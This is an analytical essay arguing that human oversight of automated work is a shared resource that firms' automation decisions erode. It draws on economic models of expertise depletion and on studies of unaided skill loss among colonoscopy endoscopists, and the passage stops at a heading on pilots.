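# Human oversight as a public good and how private automation decisions erode it

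## What it means to treat human oversight as a shared resource

Human oversight of automated work means that people check what a machine produces and step in when it is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many companies promise it in their policies. Each firm or agency mostly decides for itself how much oversight to keep, by comparing what its reviewers cost with what they save it.

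Suppose an engineering office uses software to replace the eight people who recheck the load calculations for its buildings. The office saves eight salaries. It also pays for some of the errors the software misses, because clients complain and sometimes sue. But somebody who buys one of the buildings ten years later may inherit an undersized beam. A rival office that used to hire its senior checkers from this one finds fewer to hire, and so does the city's building department, which recruits its inspectors from the same trade. None of them had a say in the decision, and their losses don't appear in the office's accounts.

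Economists call such losses external costs because they fall on people other than the decision-maker, who therefore does not count them. The office has reduced oversight capacity, the ability of people and institutions to notice, judge and correct errors in work, including automated work. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) also defines human oversight as a capacity, to monitor, interpret and intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it as a deliberate activity, but adds that an overseer can intervene only with enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. The distinction matters because a firm can keep up the activity long after the capacity has gone, simply by having somebody click "approve".

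Gaube and colleagues also point out that oversight is often spread over several people and organizations. An operator monitors individual outputs, a specialist reviews borderline cases, developers track the system's behaviour over months, and a compliance officer checks that the others talk to each other. No single employer owns all of this oversight, which is the starting point for treating it as a shared resource.

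### Caught errors and scarce experts

Two rather different things go by the name of a shared resource here, and much of the writing on the subject runs them together.

One shared benefit of human oversight is that it catches errors. If an engineer finds and reports a mistake in a design table that the whole trade uses, everyone who uses the table is safer, and one user's safety takes nothing away from another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry defines a public good as non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily keep others from using it. A caught error only comes close to meeting this definition, because a firm can keep its discoveries to itself. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper on an economy full of AI agents, expect firms to guard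 records of rare failures as private assets, and other firms to repeat errors that somebody has already found.

Shared expertise, the stock of skilled people in a profession on whom many organizations and regulators draw, is a common-pool resource. Ostrom (2009) uses this term in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, for a stock that is hard to fence off and that leaves less for others whenever someone draws on it. Experts are rivalrous, like fish or groundwater, because an engineer who works for one office this year is not available to the office next door, yet any employer in the trade may still try to hire that engineer. The textbook definition in CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* fits a profession even better, since it describes a resource that is open to everyone inside a community of users but closed to outsiders.

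In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) describes the same pool of professionals both as a commons that employers can overuse and as a public good that gives everybody regulatory capacity and help in a crisis. Each description fits some kinds of resource, but they differ in how harm grows with the number of users. A flaw in a table that a thousand offices use can harm all of them, whereas a missing expert leaves a shortage of one person, however many offices wanted to hire her.

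The comparison with a fishery also needs some care, because an office that hires an experienced engineer does not remove her from the stock as a trawler removes a fish from the sea. It pays her the going wage, and she can leave. The stock shrinks when people retire and nobody has trained their successors. Lovett recognizes this and locates the damage in what he calls the regeneration mechanism, the years of junior work in which novices become experts. An employer who hires experienced people and trains none therefore draws on the commons without replenishing it.

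### How the loss reaches other organizations

Automation erodes human oversight most slowly through hiring. Lovett gives a persuasive account of the incentives. Firms used to hire juniors because they had junior work to do, and they trained the profession as a by-product. Once software does that work, a firm can cut those jobs and count on hiring experienced staff trained by other firms. The firm keeps all the savings, while every employer in the field shares the eventual shortage of experienced staff.

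Errors spread faster with AI. Lovett cites a survey by Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) in which 40% of full-time employees had received flawed AI-generated material in the past month, and spent nearly two hours on average dealing with each instance. The sender saved time by leaving the recipient to deal with the flaws. If both work for the same company, the company loses the recipient's time and has a reason to stop the practice. It has much less reason to do so if the recipient is a customer or a supplier.

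How badly firms neglect errors that spread beyond them depends on how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes this for computer systems whose reliability depends on many people's care. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs makes all the effort, the others free-ride, and the total is too low. Adding more parties of the same kind widens the shortfall, because the ideal amount of effort rises with the number who benefit while the actual amount stays the same. But when a system is only as reliable as its most careless contributor, and all contributors are alike, Varian finds no shortfall in the best of the several possible outcomes, because no party can rely on others to make up for its own carelessness. Shared reliability is therefore not always neglected, and each industry has to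 be examined to see whether a careful firm can make up for a careless one.

Regulators draw on the same pool of people as the firms they regulate. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* claims that the EU's AI Office must get much of its expertise from the organizations it oversees. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because a regulator that cannot train its own inspectors depends on others to train them. Catalini and colleagues likewise treat a shortage of people who can check machines as a problem for government capacity as well as for jobs.

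Automation can also reduce independent judgment, even when every firm's own work improves. An independent check is a review whose mistakes are not systematically the same as those of the thing reviewed. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten and their misses are unrelated, one error in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same errors, one in ten gets past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Such shared mistakes are called correlated errors, and they become likely in a monoculture, where many organizations rely on the same model or very similar ones. An office that replaces its checkers with the program everyone else uses may well make fewer mistakes, but it also removes a second opinion that its clients and their insurers relied on. Catalini and colleagues expect the same problem where firms use AI to check AI, with shared blind spots leading to false confidence in the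 check.

Layoffs have a further external cost because dismissed workers spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this lost spending, which is unrelated to catching errors.

### Twenty firms, each with a review team

In a hypothetical example, twenty firms each spend 1.0 million a year on a review team. A firm that drops its team saves that 1.0 million but loses 0.3 million through its own missed errors, for a net gain of 0.7 million. Its decision also costs each of the other nineteen firms 0.1 million, through any mix of the routes above, or 1.9 million in total. The firm therefore has an incentive to drop its team even though the twenty firms together lose 1.2 million.

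The firm will still drop its team, whatever the others do. If all nineteen rivals keep their reviewers, it gains 0.7 million by dropping its own. If all nineteen have dropped theirs, it suffers 1.9 million of damage that it cannot prevent, but it is still 0.7 million better off without reviewers than with them. So all twenty drop their teams, and each gains 0.7 million but loses 1.9 million, leaving it 1.2 million worse off than at the start. The first few firms to drop their teams benefit at first, but once nine have done so, even those nine are worse off than when everyone had reviewers. This is a twenty-player prisoner's dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the two-player version to explain why markets undersupply public goods.

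The result depends on the size of the spillover. If it falls from 0.1 million to 0.03 million per firm and nothing else changes, each firm loses 19 × 0.03 = 0.57 million from the others' decisions, which is less than the 0.7 million it gains from its own. If all twenty automate, each is 0.13 million better off, and a rule that forced them to keep their reviewers would waste money. The break-even spillover is the private gain divided by the number of other firms, 0.7 ÷ 19, or about 0.037 million.

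| Cost to each other firm | Gain to a firm that drops its team | Loss to the other nineteen together | Result for each firm if all twenty do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1m | 0.7m | 1.9m | 1.2m worse off |
| 0.037m | 0.7m | 0.7m | about even |
| 0.03m | 0.7m | 0.57m | 0.13m better off |

At break-even, the spillover is less than 4% of what the review team cost. A firm would not notice a loss of that size from one rival's decision or be able to trace it, but any larger spillover makes the whole round of automation a net loss. It is therefore hard to be confident that an industry has automated too much, because that requires knowing the spillover fairly precisely, and it is the only figure in the example that no firm records in its accounts.

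If somebody did know the size of the spillover, the textbook remedy would be a fine. Where efforts add up, Varian recommends setting the fine equal to the costs imposed on the others and charging it to whoever can prevent the failure at the lowest cost. With a spillover of 0.1 million, a charge modelled on this rule would be 1.9 million, and each of the twenty firms would keep its team. With a spillover of 0.03 million, the charge would be 0.57 million, and the firms would rightly pay it and automate.

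Real spillovers are unlikely to add up so neatly. A profession can probably lose the training places of two or three employers with little harm, then be seriously harmed by losing the next few. The example also leaves out the passage of time, which formal models of expertise include.

### Harm that stays inside the firm

The firm that drops its reviewers bears the 0.3 million in the example, so this is not an external cost, and the firm has every reason to count it. If the firm guesses wrong and its own missed errors cost 1.3 million, the decision was a bad one for the firm and its shareholders, but that loss gives nobody outside the firm grounds for complaint.

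Much of the writing on automation and lost skill concerns this kind of internal harm, including the paper nearly everyone cites, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses the control rooms of process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers who think human operators unreliable automate their work but leave them the tasks the designers cannot automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Manual skill deteriorates without use, so experienced operators who have spent years watching a machine may be inexperienced when they have to take control. They are also likely to need more skill than usual then, because something has gone wrong with the process. A classroom course cannot make up for the missing practice, since this kind of knowledge grows only through use and feedback. Her last irony is that the most successful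 automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Such an operator's unaided performance, meaning how well he does the task without the automated tool, has declined. The plant that automated suffers for it, and can pay for simulator practice if it thinks the risk worth the money. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. Users approve one request after another until they stop reading them. The three argue that long use also wears down the critical skills that oversight needs. Here too, the user's employer is the first to suffer.

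Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that most of the people monitoring automated plants had previously been manual operators, and that there was some concern that the plants were relying on skills later generations of operators could not be expected to have. If a plant trains its own staff and keeps them for life, the loss of those skills is its own problem. But if operators move between plants, a plant that no longer gives anyone manual experience shrinks the pool from which all the plants hire, which makes the loss an externality.

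### What must be true for the claim to hold

The condition most open to doubt is that people must still catch errors that machines miss. Bainbridge thought that the human monitor often had an impossible task. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a screen on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, and monitors have to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a more recent controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while they missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) predicts that human oversight will remain essential only as long as people can compete with machines at monitoring. It also notes that some commentators think the law should push people out of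 the loop in some areas, because human involvement creates more problems than it solves.

Yet organizations still rely heavily on human judgment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports a study of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. That figure shows dependence on evaluators but is little evidence of whether they are any good. Reviewers meet the condition if they catch some errors that the machine passes and those errors cost more than the reviewers do, even if the reviewers are no better than the machine on average. A reviewer who approves everything does not meet it, so a firm that dismisses him deprives nobody of useful oversight. Where software makes fewer and less harmful mistakes than the people it replaced, fewer errors spread beyond the firm, and customers and rivals gain from its decision.

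The benefit must also reach people who do not pay for it. If courts and contracts made the engineering office pay for every beam that failed, even after the building was sold, the office would take those costs into account. If its engineers never changed employers, rivals would lose nothing when it stopped training them. How far a benefit spreads depends on law and technology as much as on the nature of the work, and it can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of radio, which was once a public good because broadcasters could not exclude listeners who had not paid, but no longer is.

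Finally, the capacity must be slow to rebuild. Missed errors do harm even if a firm could rehire its reviewers next month, but a shortage of experts would hardly matter if an office could train a new checker in six weeks, because wages would rise a little and offices would train more. Lovett puts the delay at 5 to 20 years. If employers began to cut entry-level posts in 2023, the gap among experienced staff would appear between 2030 and 2045. The market for senior staff would therefore look normal today whether or not Lovett is right. He calls the depletion of whole professions a prediction, not an observed outcome, and limits it to occupations in which AI takes over the tasks that novices learned on and novices cannot easily learn the same things elsewhere. Nursing and the building trades, where people learn with their hands, are much less exposed.

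Better training could shorten the delay. Catalini and colleagues want governments to pay for what they call flight simulators for work, so that people can become experts without doing the junior jobs. Bainbridge also favoured simulators, along with regular periods of manual control where a plant could tolerate them, but she noted that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

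## Economic models of how shared expertise runs down

Expertise runs down over years, whereas the twenty firms in the example above dropped their review teams in a single round and the damage followed at once. The people who let expertise decline are also mostly not the ones who later suffer from its loss. Two papers from February 2026 try to model this process. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, proves theorems about what a community knows. Catalini and colleagues ask how much of the machines' output people can feasibly check.

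### Two signals from one effort

A doctor choosing a treatment needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as the patient's symptoms. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that knowledge of the case has no value on its own, since a doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat a disease she doesn't understand. General knowledge is a public good because it belongs to the whole community, whereas the doctors themselves are a common-pool resource.

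When a doctor works through a hard case, her effort produces two signals. The private one tells her about the patient. The public one adds a little to what the profession knows and reaches others through conversation or the internet. She benefits from her effort only through the private signal. The model assumes that each person's contribution to shared knowledge is so small that they ignore it. Similarly, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system, but gains very little from writing up the fix for strangers.

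If she has an AI system that advises on the particular patient, its advice replaces the private signal. She then already knows most of what she needs to about the case, so another hour of her own work adds less than before, and she works fewer hours. Her decisions today improve, but the public signal was a by-product of the hours she no longer works, and the AI in the basic model adds nothing to general knowledge.

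The stock would survive this if knowledge lasted for ever, but new diseases, drugs and financial products keep arriving. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock by X, the precision of the community's best estimate of the general facts (one divided by the variance). From one generation to the next it follows

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

where e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is the public information in a unit of effort, and Σ² is a measure of how far the truth moves in the meantime. Effort raises X and drift lowers it.

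### How quickly the stock falls

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) reduce this to something simpler in a critique of the model, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons: collective intelligence beyond AI-induced knowledge collapse*, which shares its main title with Lovett's paper. Their sketch is

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

where G is the stock on a scale from 0 to 1, δ is the share of it that goes out of date each period, and λ is the rate at which effort replenishes it. They call this a heuristic and don't claim to have derived it from the original.

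Suppose the stock of knowledge depreciates at a rate δ of 0.1 per period, and effort adds to it at a rate λ of 0.1. With effort at 0.8, the stock settles at 0.8, where the 0.08 lost each period equals the 0.08 added. If AI advice then halves effort to 0.4, the inflow drops to 0.04 and the stock falls gradually towards 0.4, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each period. If a period is a year, the savings from AI arrive immediately, but half the loss takes about 6.6 years (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9) to appear. The speed depends only on δ. In a field where knowledge becomes outdated at 3% a year, half the loss would take nearly 23 years.

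With effort held fixed, the sketch omits the feedback that produces collapse. In the full model, effort depends on the stock, because knowing the details of a case is worth less to a doctor who understands less medicine. If, for illustration, effort were always half the current stock, it would still start at 0.4, but it would then fall as the stock fell, and there would be no level at which the decline stopped.

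| Periods after AI arrives | Stock if effort stays at 0.4 | Stock if effort is half the current stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

After five periods the two paths are still less than 0.02 apart, so even good early data from a real profession would hardly show whether its expertise would settle at a lower level or fall to zero.

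### When the decline ends in collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. A person's disutility from effort e is e^α/α, so effort has an elasticity of 1/(α − 1), the percentage by which it falls when the return to a little more effort falls by 1%.

If the elasticity is below 4, a community's stock of general knowledge recovers from any setback, however little is left. More accurate AI lowers the level at which the stock settles but doesn't prevent recovery. If the elasticity is above 4, there can be two stable outcomes, a high stock and none at all, with a tipping point between them. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, so a community needs a larger stock to avoid falling to zero. Past a critical accuracy, the high outcome disappears and the stock falls to zero wherever it started.

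The number 4 comes from comparing two rates. When X is tiny, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to X², while people choose effort proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, the chosen effort shrinks faster than the necessary effort as X falls. This result is exact, but the number depends on the forms the model assumes for costs and payoffs. One extension loosens the tie between private effort, e, and the public signal, which then grows with e^β, and the critical elasticity becomes 4/β. If quadrupling effort only doubles the public signal, β is one half and collapse requires an elasticity above 8.

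Even an elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that when the return to effort halves, effort falls to a sixteenth. Doctors who must pass examinations and keep a licence probably don't respond that strongly, though volunteers who answer strangers' questions online might. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that minimum years of medical training make effort less elastic. The model therefore gives little reason to expect total collapse in a licensed profession, but its milder result, that better advice leaves a smaller stock of shared expertise, holds at any elasticity.

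### Why more accurate advice can do harm

In this model, a better tool can leave later generations worse off even if everyone uses it sensibly. Greater accuracy improves the advice on each case but reduces the stock of general knowledge. As accuracy rises, the benefit of further improvement shrinks because the advice is already nearly always right, while the harm grows because each further loss of knowledge matters more when the community has little left. The authors prove that, under a mild condition on how much people already know about their own case, long-run welfare rises with accuracy up to a finite level, which can be zero, and falls beyond it.

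Where collapse is possible, the best accuracy is lower than the critical accuracy, but may be only slightly lower. As the number of people pooling their knowledge grows very large, the ratio of the best accuracy to the critical accuracy approaches 1/α. In this case α is below 1.25, so a regulator who achieved exactly the best accuracy would be at more than four-fifths of the critical level.

The theorem covers welfare only after the stock of general knowledge has settled, so it excludes the generations that get good advice while that knowledge is still plentiful. If the decline is slow, that could be many people. Counting them would probably make the optimal level of AI accuracy higher than the one in the theorem.

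Acemoglu and colleagues derive two remedies. A regulator could add random noise to the AI's advice, which caps its accuracy. If the stock of shared expertise has fallen too far, but not beyond recovery, their best policy is to withhold the advice completely until the stock recovers, then permit it up to the best long-run accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically hopeless, since no developer wants to degrade its own product, and a developer that did so alone would lose its customers. It would also mean deliberately giving today's patients worse advice.

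The other remedy is to get better at pooling what people learn. In the model this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, and Kallel and El Louadi prefer it because one country can do it alone, through universities, standards bodies and open repositories. But it gives little protection against rapidly improving AI, because in very large communities the critical accuracy rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who share. Going from a thousand people to a million roughly doubles it.

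### Cheap work and costly checking

Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and firms accumulate data, but the cost of verification falls slowly, if at all, because a person needs time to read the result, experience to judge it, and often a long wait to see how things turn out. They call the difference between what machines can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap". This gap plausibly explains why the first AI products to sell widely produced chat, pictures and short pieces of code, all of which a user can check in seconds.

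When work is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, competition pushes firms to automate it anyway. Suppose an AI system writes a structural report for $10, and an engineer needs two days, or $2,000, to check it. One report in fifty contains an error that does $150,000 of damage, of which the firm would have to pay $40,000. On average, checking prevents $3,000 of damage per report, but only $800 of that would fall on the firm. This is less than the cost of the check, so the firm skips it. The other $2,200 is the external cost of unverified deployment, which Catalini and colleagues call a "Trojan Horse" externality. They want liability rules that return this cost to the firm.

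Like Lovett, they expect the supply of checkers to shrink as junior work disappears. Meanwhile, senior staff write down what they know as training data for the systems that will replace them. People then set the aim, machines do the work, and a few overstretched experts sign it off.

The example's external cost follows from arithmetic, but the claim that the gap will keep widening depends on a forecast of the two costs. Verification is already cheap in some fields, such as formal mathematics, where a program can check a proof. Catalini and colleagues recommend monitoring tools and simulated practice to lower the cost elsewhere. Their "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply but little of it is useful, is a conjecture about what happens if those efforts fail.

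### Paying someone to look for rare errors

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that even a firm that bore the whole loss from a bad report would struggle to get it checked properly. They called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

An employer can't see whether a checker is paying attention. Suppose reading an item carefully takes effort she values at $1 and catches every error. The employer pays her a bonus for each item that turns out to be correct. If the AI errs on one item in ten, careful reading raises her chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI errs on one item in a thousand, the bonus must be at least $1,000, and the employer pays it on nearly every item, because nearly every item was right before she looked.

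Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove this in general in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. When pay rises in proportion to the number of correct items, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as one divided by the error rate. Other rules based on accuracy may slow the growth, but the required pay still rises without limit as errors become rare. Random spot checks don't help either, because nearly all the sampled items are correct too.

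Rarer errors also make checking less valuable, so a firm may be right to drop it. The paradox causes harm when errors are rare but expensive. If one case in a thousand contains an error, a check that costs $1 of effort is worth making when an error does more than $1,000 of harm. But a firm that must pay the $1,000 bonus will pay for the check only if each error costs the firm itself more than $1 million. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm in this position may delay the AI, do without the checker, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

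The theorem assumes pay can't fall below zero. If the employer could fine her $1,000 for every error she missed, she would read carefully for a wage of $1 an item. Few employers can do that, though the threat of losing a professional licence may have a similar effect. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If the employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on one item in twenty and pays her $20 for each planted error she corrects, careful reading costs the employer $1 an item on average, however reliable the AI is otherwise. The planted errors must look like real ones, or she will read only the suspicious items.

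Rare failures may also make it harder for the checker to stay skilled. In a model that *The Institutional Window* (2026) takes from Singh and colleagues, people learn only from cases that the AI gets wrong, while skill fades with time regardless. To keep up their unaided performance, they must work a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate of learning and γ is the rate of forgetting. If φ is ten times γ, they must work half the cases when the AI fails on one in ten, and 91% when it fails on one in a hundred. But if checking a correct answer teaches them even a tenth as much as finding a wrong one, the 91% drops to 48%. That is still a large share, but the size of the drop shows how much the result depends on the assumption that people learn nothing from correct answers.

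### What nobody has measured

Kallel and El Louadi's most serious objection to the collapse model is that its result depends entirely on the elasticity of effort, which nobody knows. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people put in less effort when an AI system showed them a confident prediction. That supports the direction of the effect, but effort on a single prediction is a poor guide to how much people will learn over a career.

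The best evidence so far on a shared stock comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi report a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, relative to comparable platforms and to regions with restricted access. This looks very much like a weakening public signal. But programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it. Outsiders would still lose access to that reasoning, but the fall in questions wouldn't prove that programmers know less. Nor can the elasticity be calculated from the fall alone, because nobody knows how much ChatGPT reduced the return to asking in public.

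A second objection is that AI may produce general knowledge itself. AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures are open to every biologist, and an AI assistant can help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. Kallel and El Louadi add a term to their equation for AI's contribution. In the numerical example, an AI contribution of 0.04 per period would exactly offset the lost human effort, and a larger one would increase the stock.

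Acemoglu and colleagues partly account for AI's own contribution to knowledge by adding a steady flow of "synthetic data", which AI generates without human effort. They prove that the stock of knowledge then never falls to zero, but it can still get stuck at a low level, and more accurate AI advice still reduces it. They expect synthetic data to help most where a machine can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs, and warn that elsewhere models may end up training on their own errors. But the theorem assumes that the flow of synthetic data stays constant as the advice improves. If the advances that improve the advice also speed up discovery, as AlphaFold suggests they might, the theorem doesn't establish whether the stock would fall.

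In another extension, better AI also helps people pool what they learn. If pooling improves slowly enough, general knowledge still vanishes as accuracy rises without limit. How slowly it must improve depends on the elasticity, which has not been measured.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest testing the model by checking whether AI advice gets worse as the stock of human expertise shrinks. That would test their version of the model, in which AI draws on the same stock. In the original theorems, the accuracy of the advice is fixed and people lose the understanding that makes it useful, so the model's prediction could come true even if an AI system kept giving excellent advice.

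Kallel and El Louadi's third objection is that people may spend the freed effort on learning something else. They cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved problems faster, with the largest gains among the least experienced. The study measured speed, but not whether agents used the time saved to solve harder problems and share the answers. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the collapse mechanism fails if people generally do so. They propose comparing teams that receive AI tools at different dates, counting each team's public contributions and how many people stop contributing altogether. They concede that such a study would capture only the short-run response, whereas the stock of shared expertise depends on what people do after their habits and institutions have adjusted.

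## Loss of unaided skill in colonoscopy and on the flight deck

In the economic models, people who rely on software do less of the work themselves, and shared expertise later declines. Few researchers have tested whether experienced professionals actually become worse at the work, because that means taking the software away and counting what people then miss. Colonoscopy is one of the few jobs in which this is practical. The doctor, an endoscopist, inspects the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics track the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools analyse the camera's video and mark anything that looks like a polyp.

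### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The centres were part of a trial in which the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors who had begun using AI still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before AI arrived. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the tool.

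Nineteen endoscopists performed the 1,443 unaided examinations. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%), and afterwards in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true loss could be small or alarming. They found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate as before (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), but there were too few for this to be very reassuring.

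In the same study, the detection rate on days when the AI was on was 25.3%, which is also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, though that difference is not statistically significant. If the patients and doctors had stayed the same, a useful tool should have raised the rate above 28.4%. Doctors who had lost skill might well do worse both with and without the AI, but so would doctors who were rushed or whose patients had fewer adenomas.

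### Patients, workload or effort

The patients were slightly younger after AI arrived, which lowers detection, and slightly more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age, sex and symptoms barely changed the odds ratio (from 0.70 to 0.69), so these differences don't explain the drop. But the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come. Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and those people may have differed in ways nobody recorded. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds that the study compared different seasons.

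The same suspension raised the number of examinations in the study from 795 to 1,382. The extra examinations may only have filled the time that screening used to take, so they don't necessarily mean a heavier workload. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would be the best sign of hurry. A conference abstract from Montreal, *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, gives a little evidence against tiredness as the cause. Unaided detection there was 39.4% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 40.9% in later ones, while detection with AI fell from 49.9% to 39.9%.

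Reduced effort seems a more plausible explanation than a real loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They also argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months just because time had passed. That argument counts equally against the idea that three months of part-time AI use destroyed abilities built up over decades. Effort can change in a week. The difference matters for shared expertise because a doctor who has lost a skill will still lack it at the next employer, but one who has stopped looking as hard can start again.

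The journal printed several replies. Gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov pointed to an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists' eyes moved a shorter distance across the image when AI was on. They think doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is off. That may be right, but a patient examined without AI still gets the lower detection rate. In their own reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

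### Later studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that correlates with adenoma detection and needs no laboratory analysis. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. That final rate was not significantly different from their initial rate after adjustment for differences between the doctors.

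So neither group got measurably worse. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors' odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish drop. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

The two results may also be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger while doctors are using AI and fades after they stop, which again seems more like a change of habit than a loss of skill.

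A Japanese study fits this account less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half the examination rooms of one centre from 2021 to 2023, so its doctors presumably alternated much as the Polish ones did. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), which covers 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Over three years, ordinary learning could have masked some decline.

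*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, raises a different concern, that the AI's marks may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Doctors found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate without AI as with it, and they also found more of the larger adenomas. However, Okumura and colleagues matched the two groups of patients but did not randomize them, so the group examined without AI may simply have been sicker.

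Together, these studies make it plausible that unaided detection drops while doctors alternate between aided and unaided colonoscopies, at least in some clinics. They don't show that experienced doctors lose the underlying skill.

### What the AI adds while it is on

Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic gained 8.1 points with the AI on and lost 6.0 with it off, its overall detection rate would rise as long as it used AI in more than about 43% of examinations (6.0 ÷ 14.1). Most clinics with the tool probably use it much more often than that. In a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' health system, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network,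 study finds*.

But the 8.1-point gain may overstate AI's benefit. AI adds less where doctors already find many adenomas. In a trial of 1,373 patients that appears among the abstracts in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, doctors found adenomas in 54.7% of patients when they used AI and 53.9% when they didn't. Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that trials exaggerate the gain, because the unaided examinations are often done by doctors who otherwise use AI. If these doctors have become worse without it, part of the measured gain only makes up for skill they lost by using it.

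*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) notes that no randomized trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, and many of the additional lesions it detects are tiny adenomas. HMP Global Learning Network reports more encouraging results from a conference paper by Butt and colleagues. In the AI era, 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21% before. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so any doubts about the Polish result on that ground apply here too.

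### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

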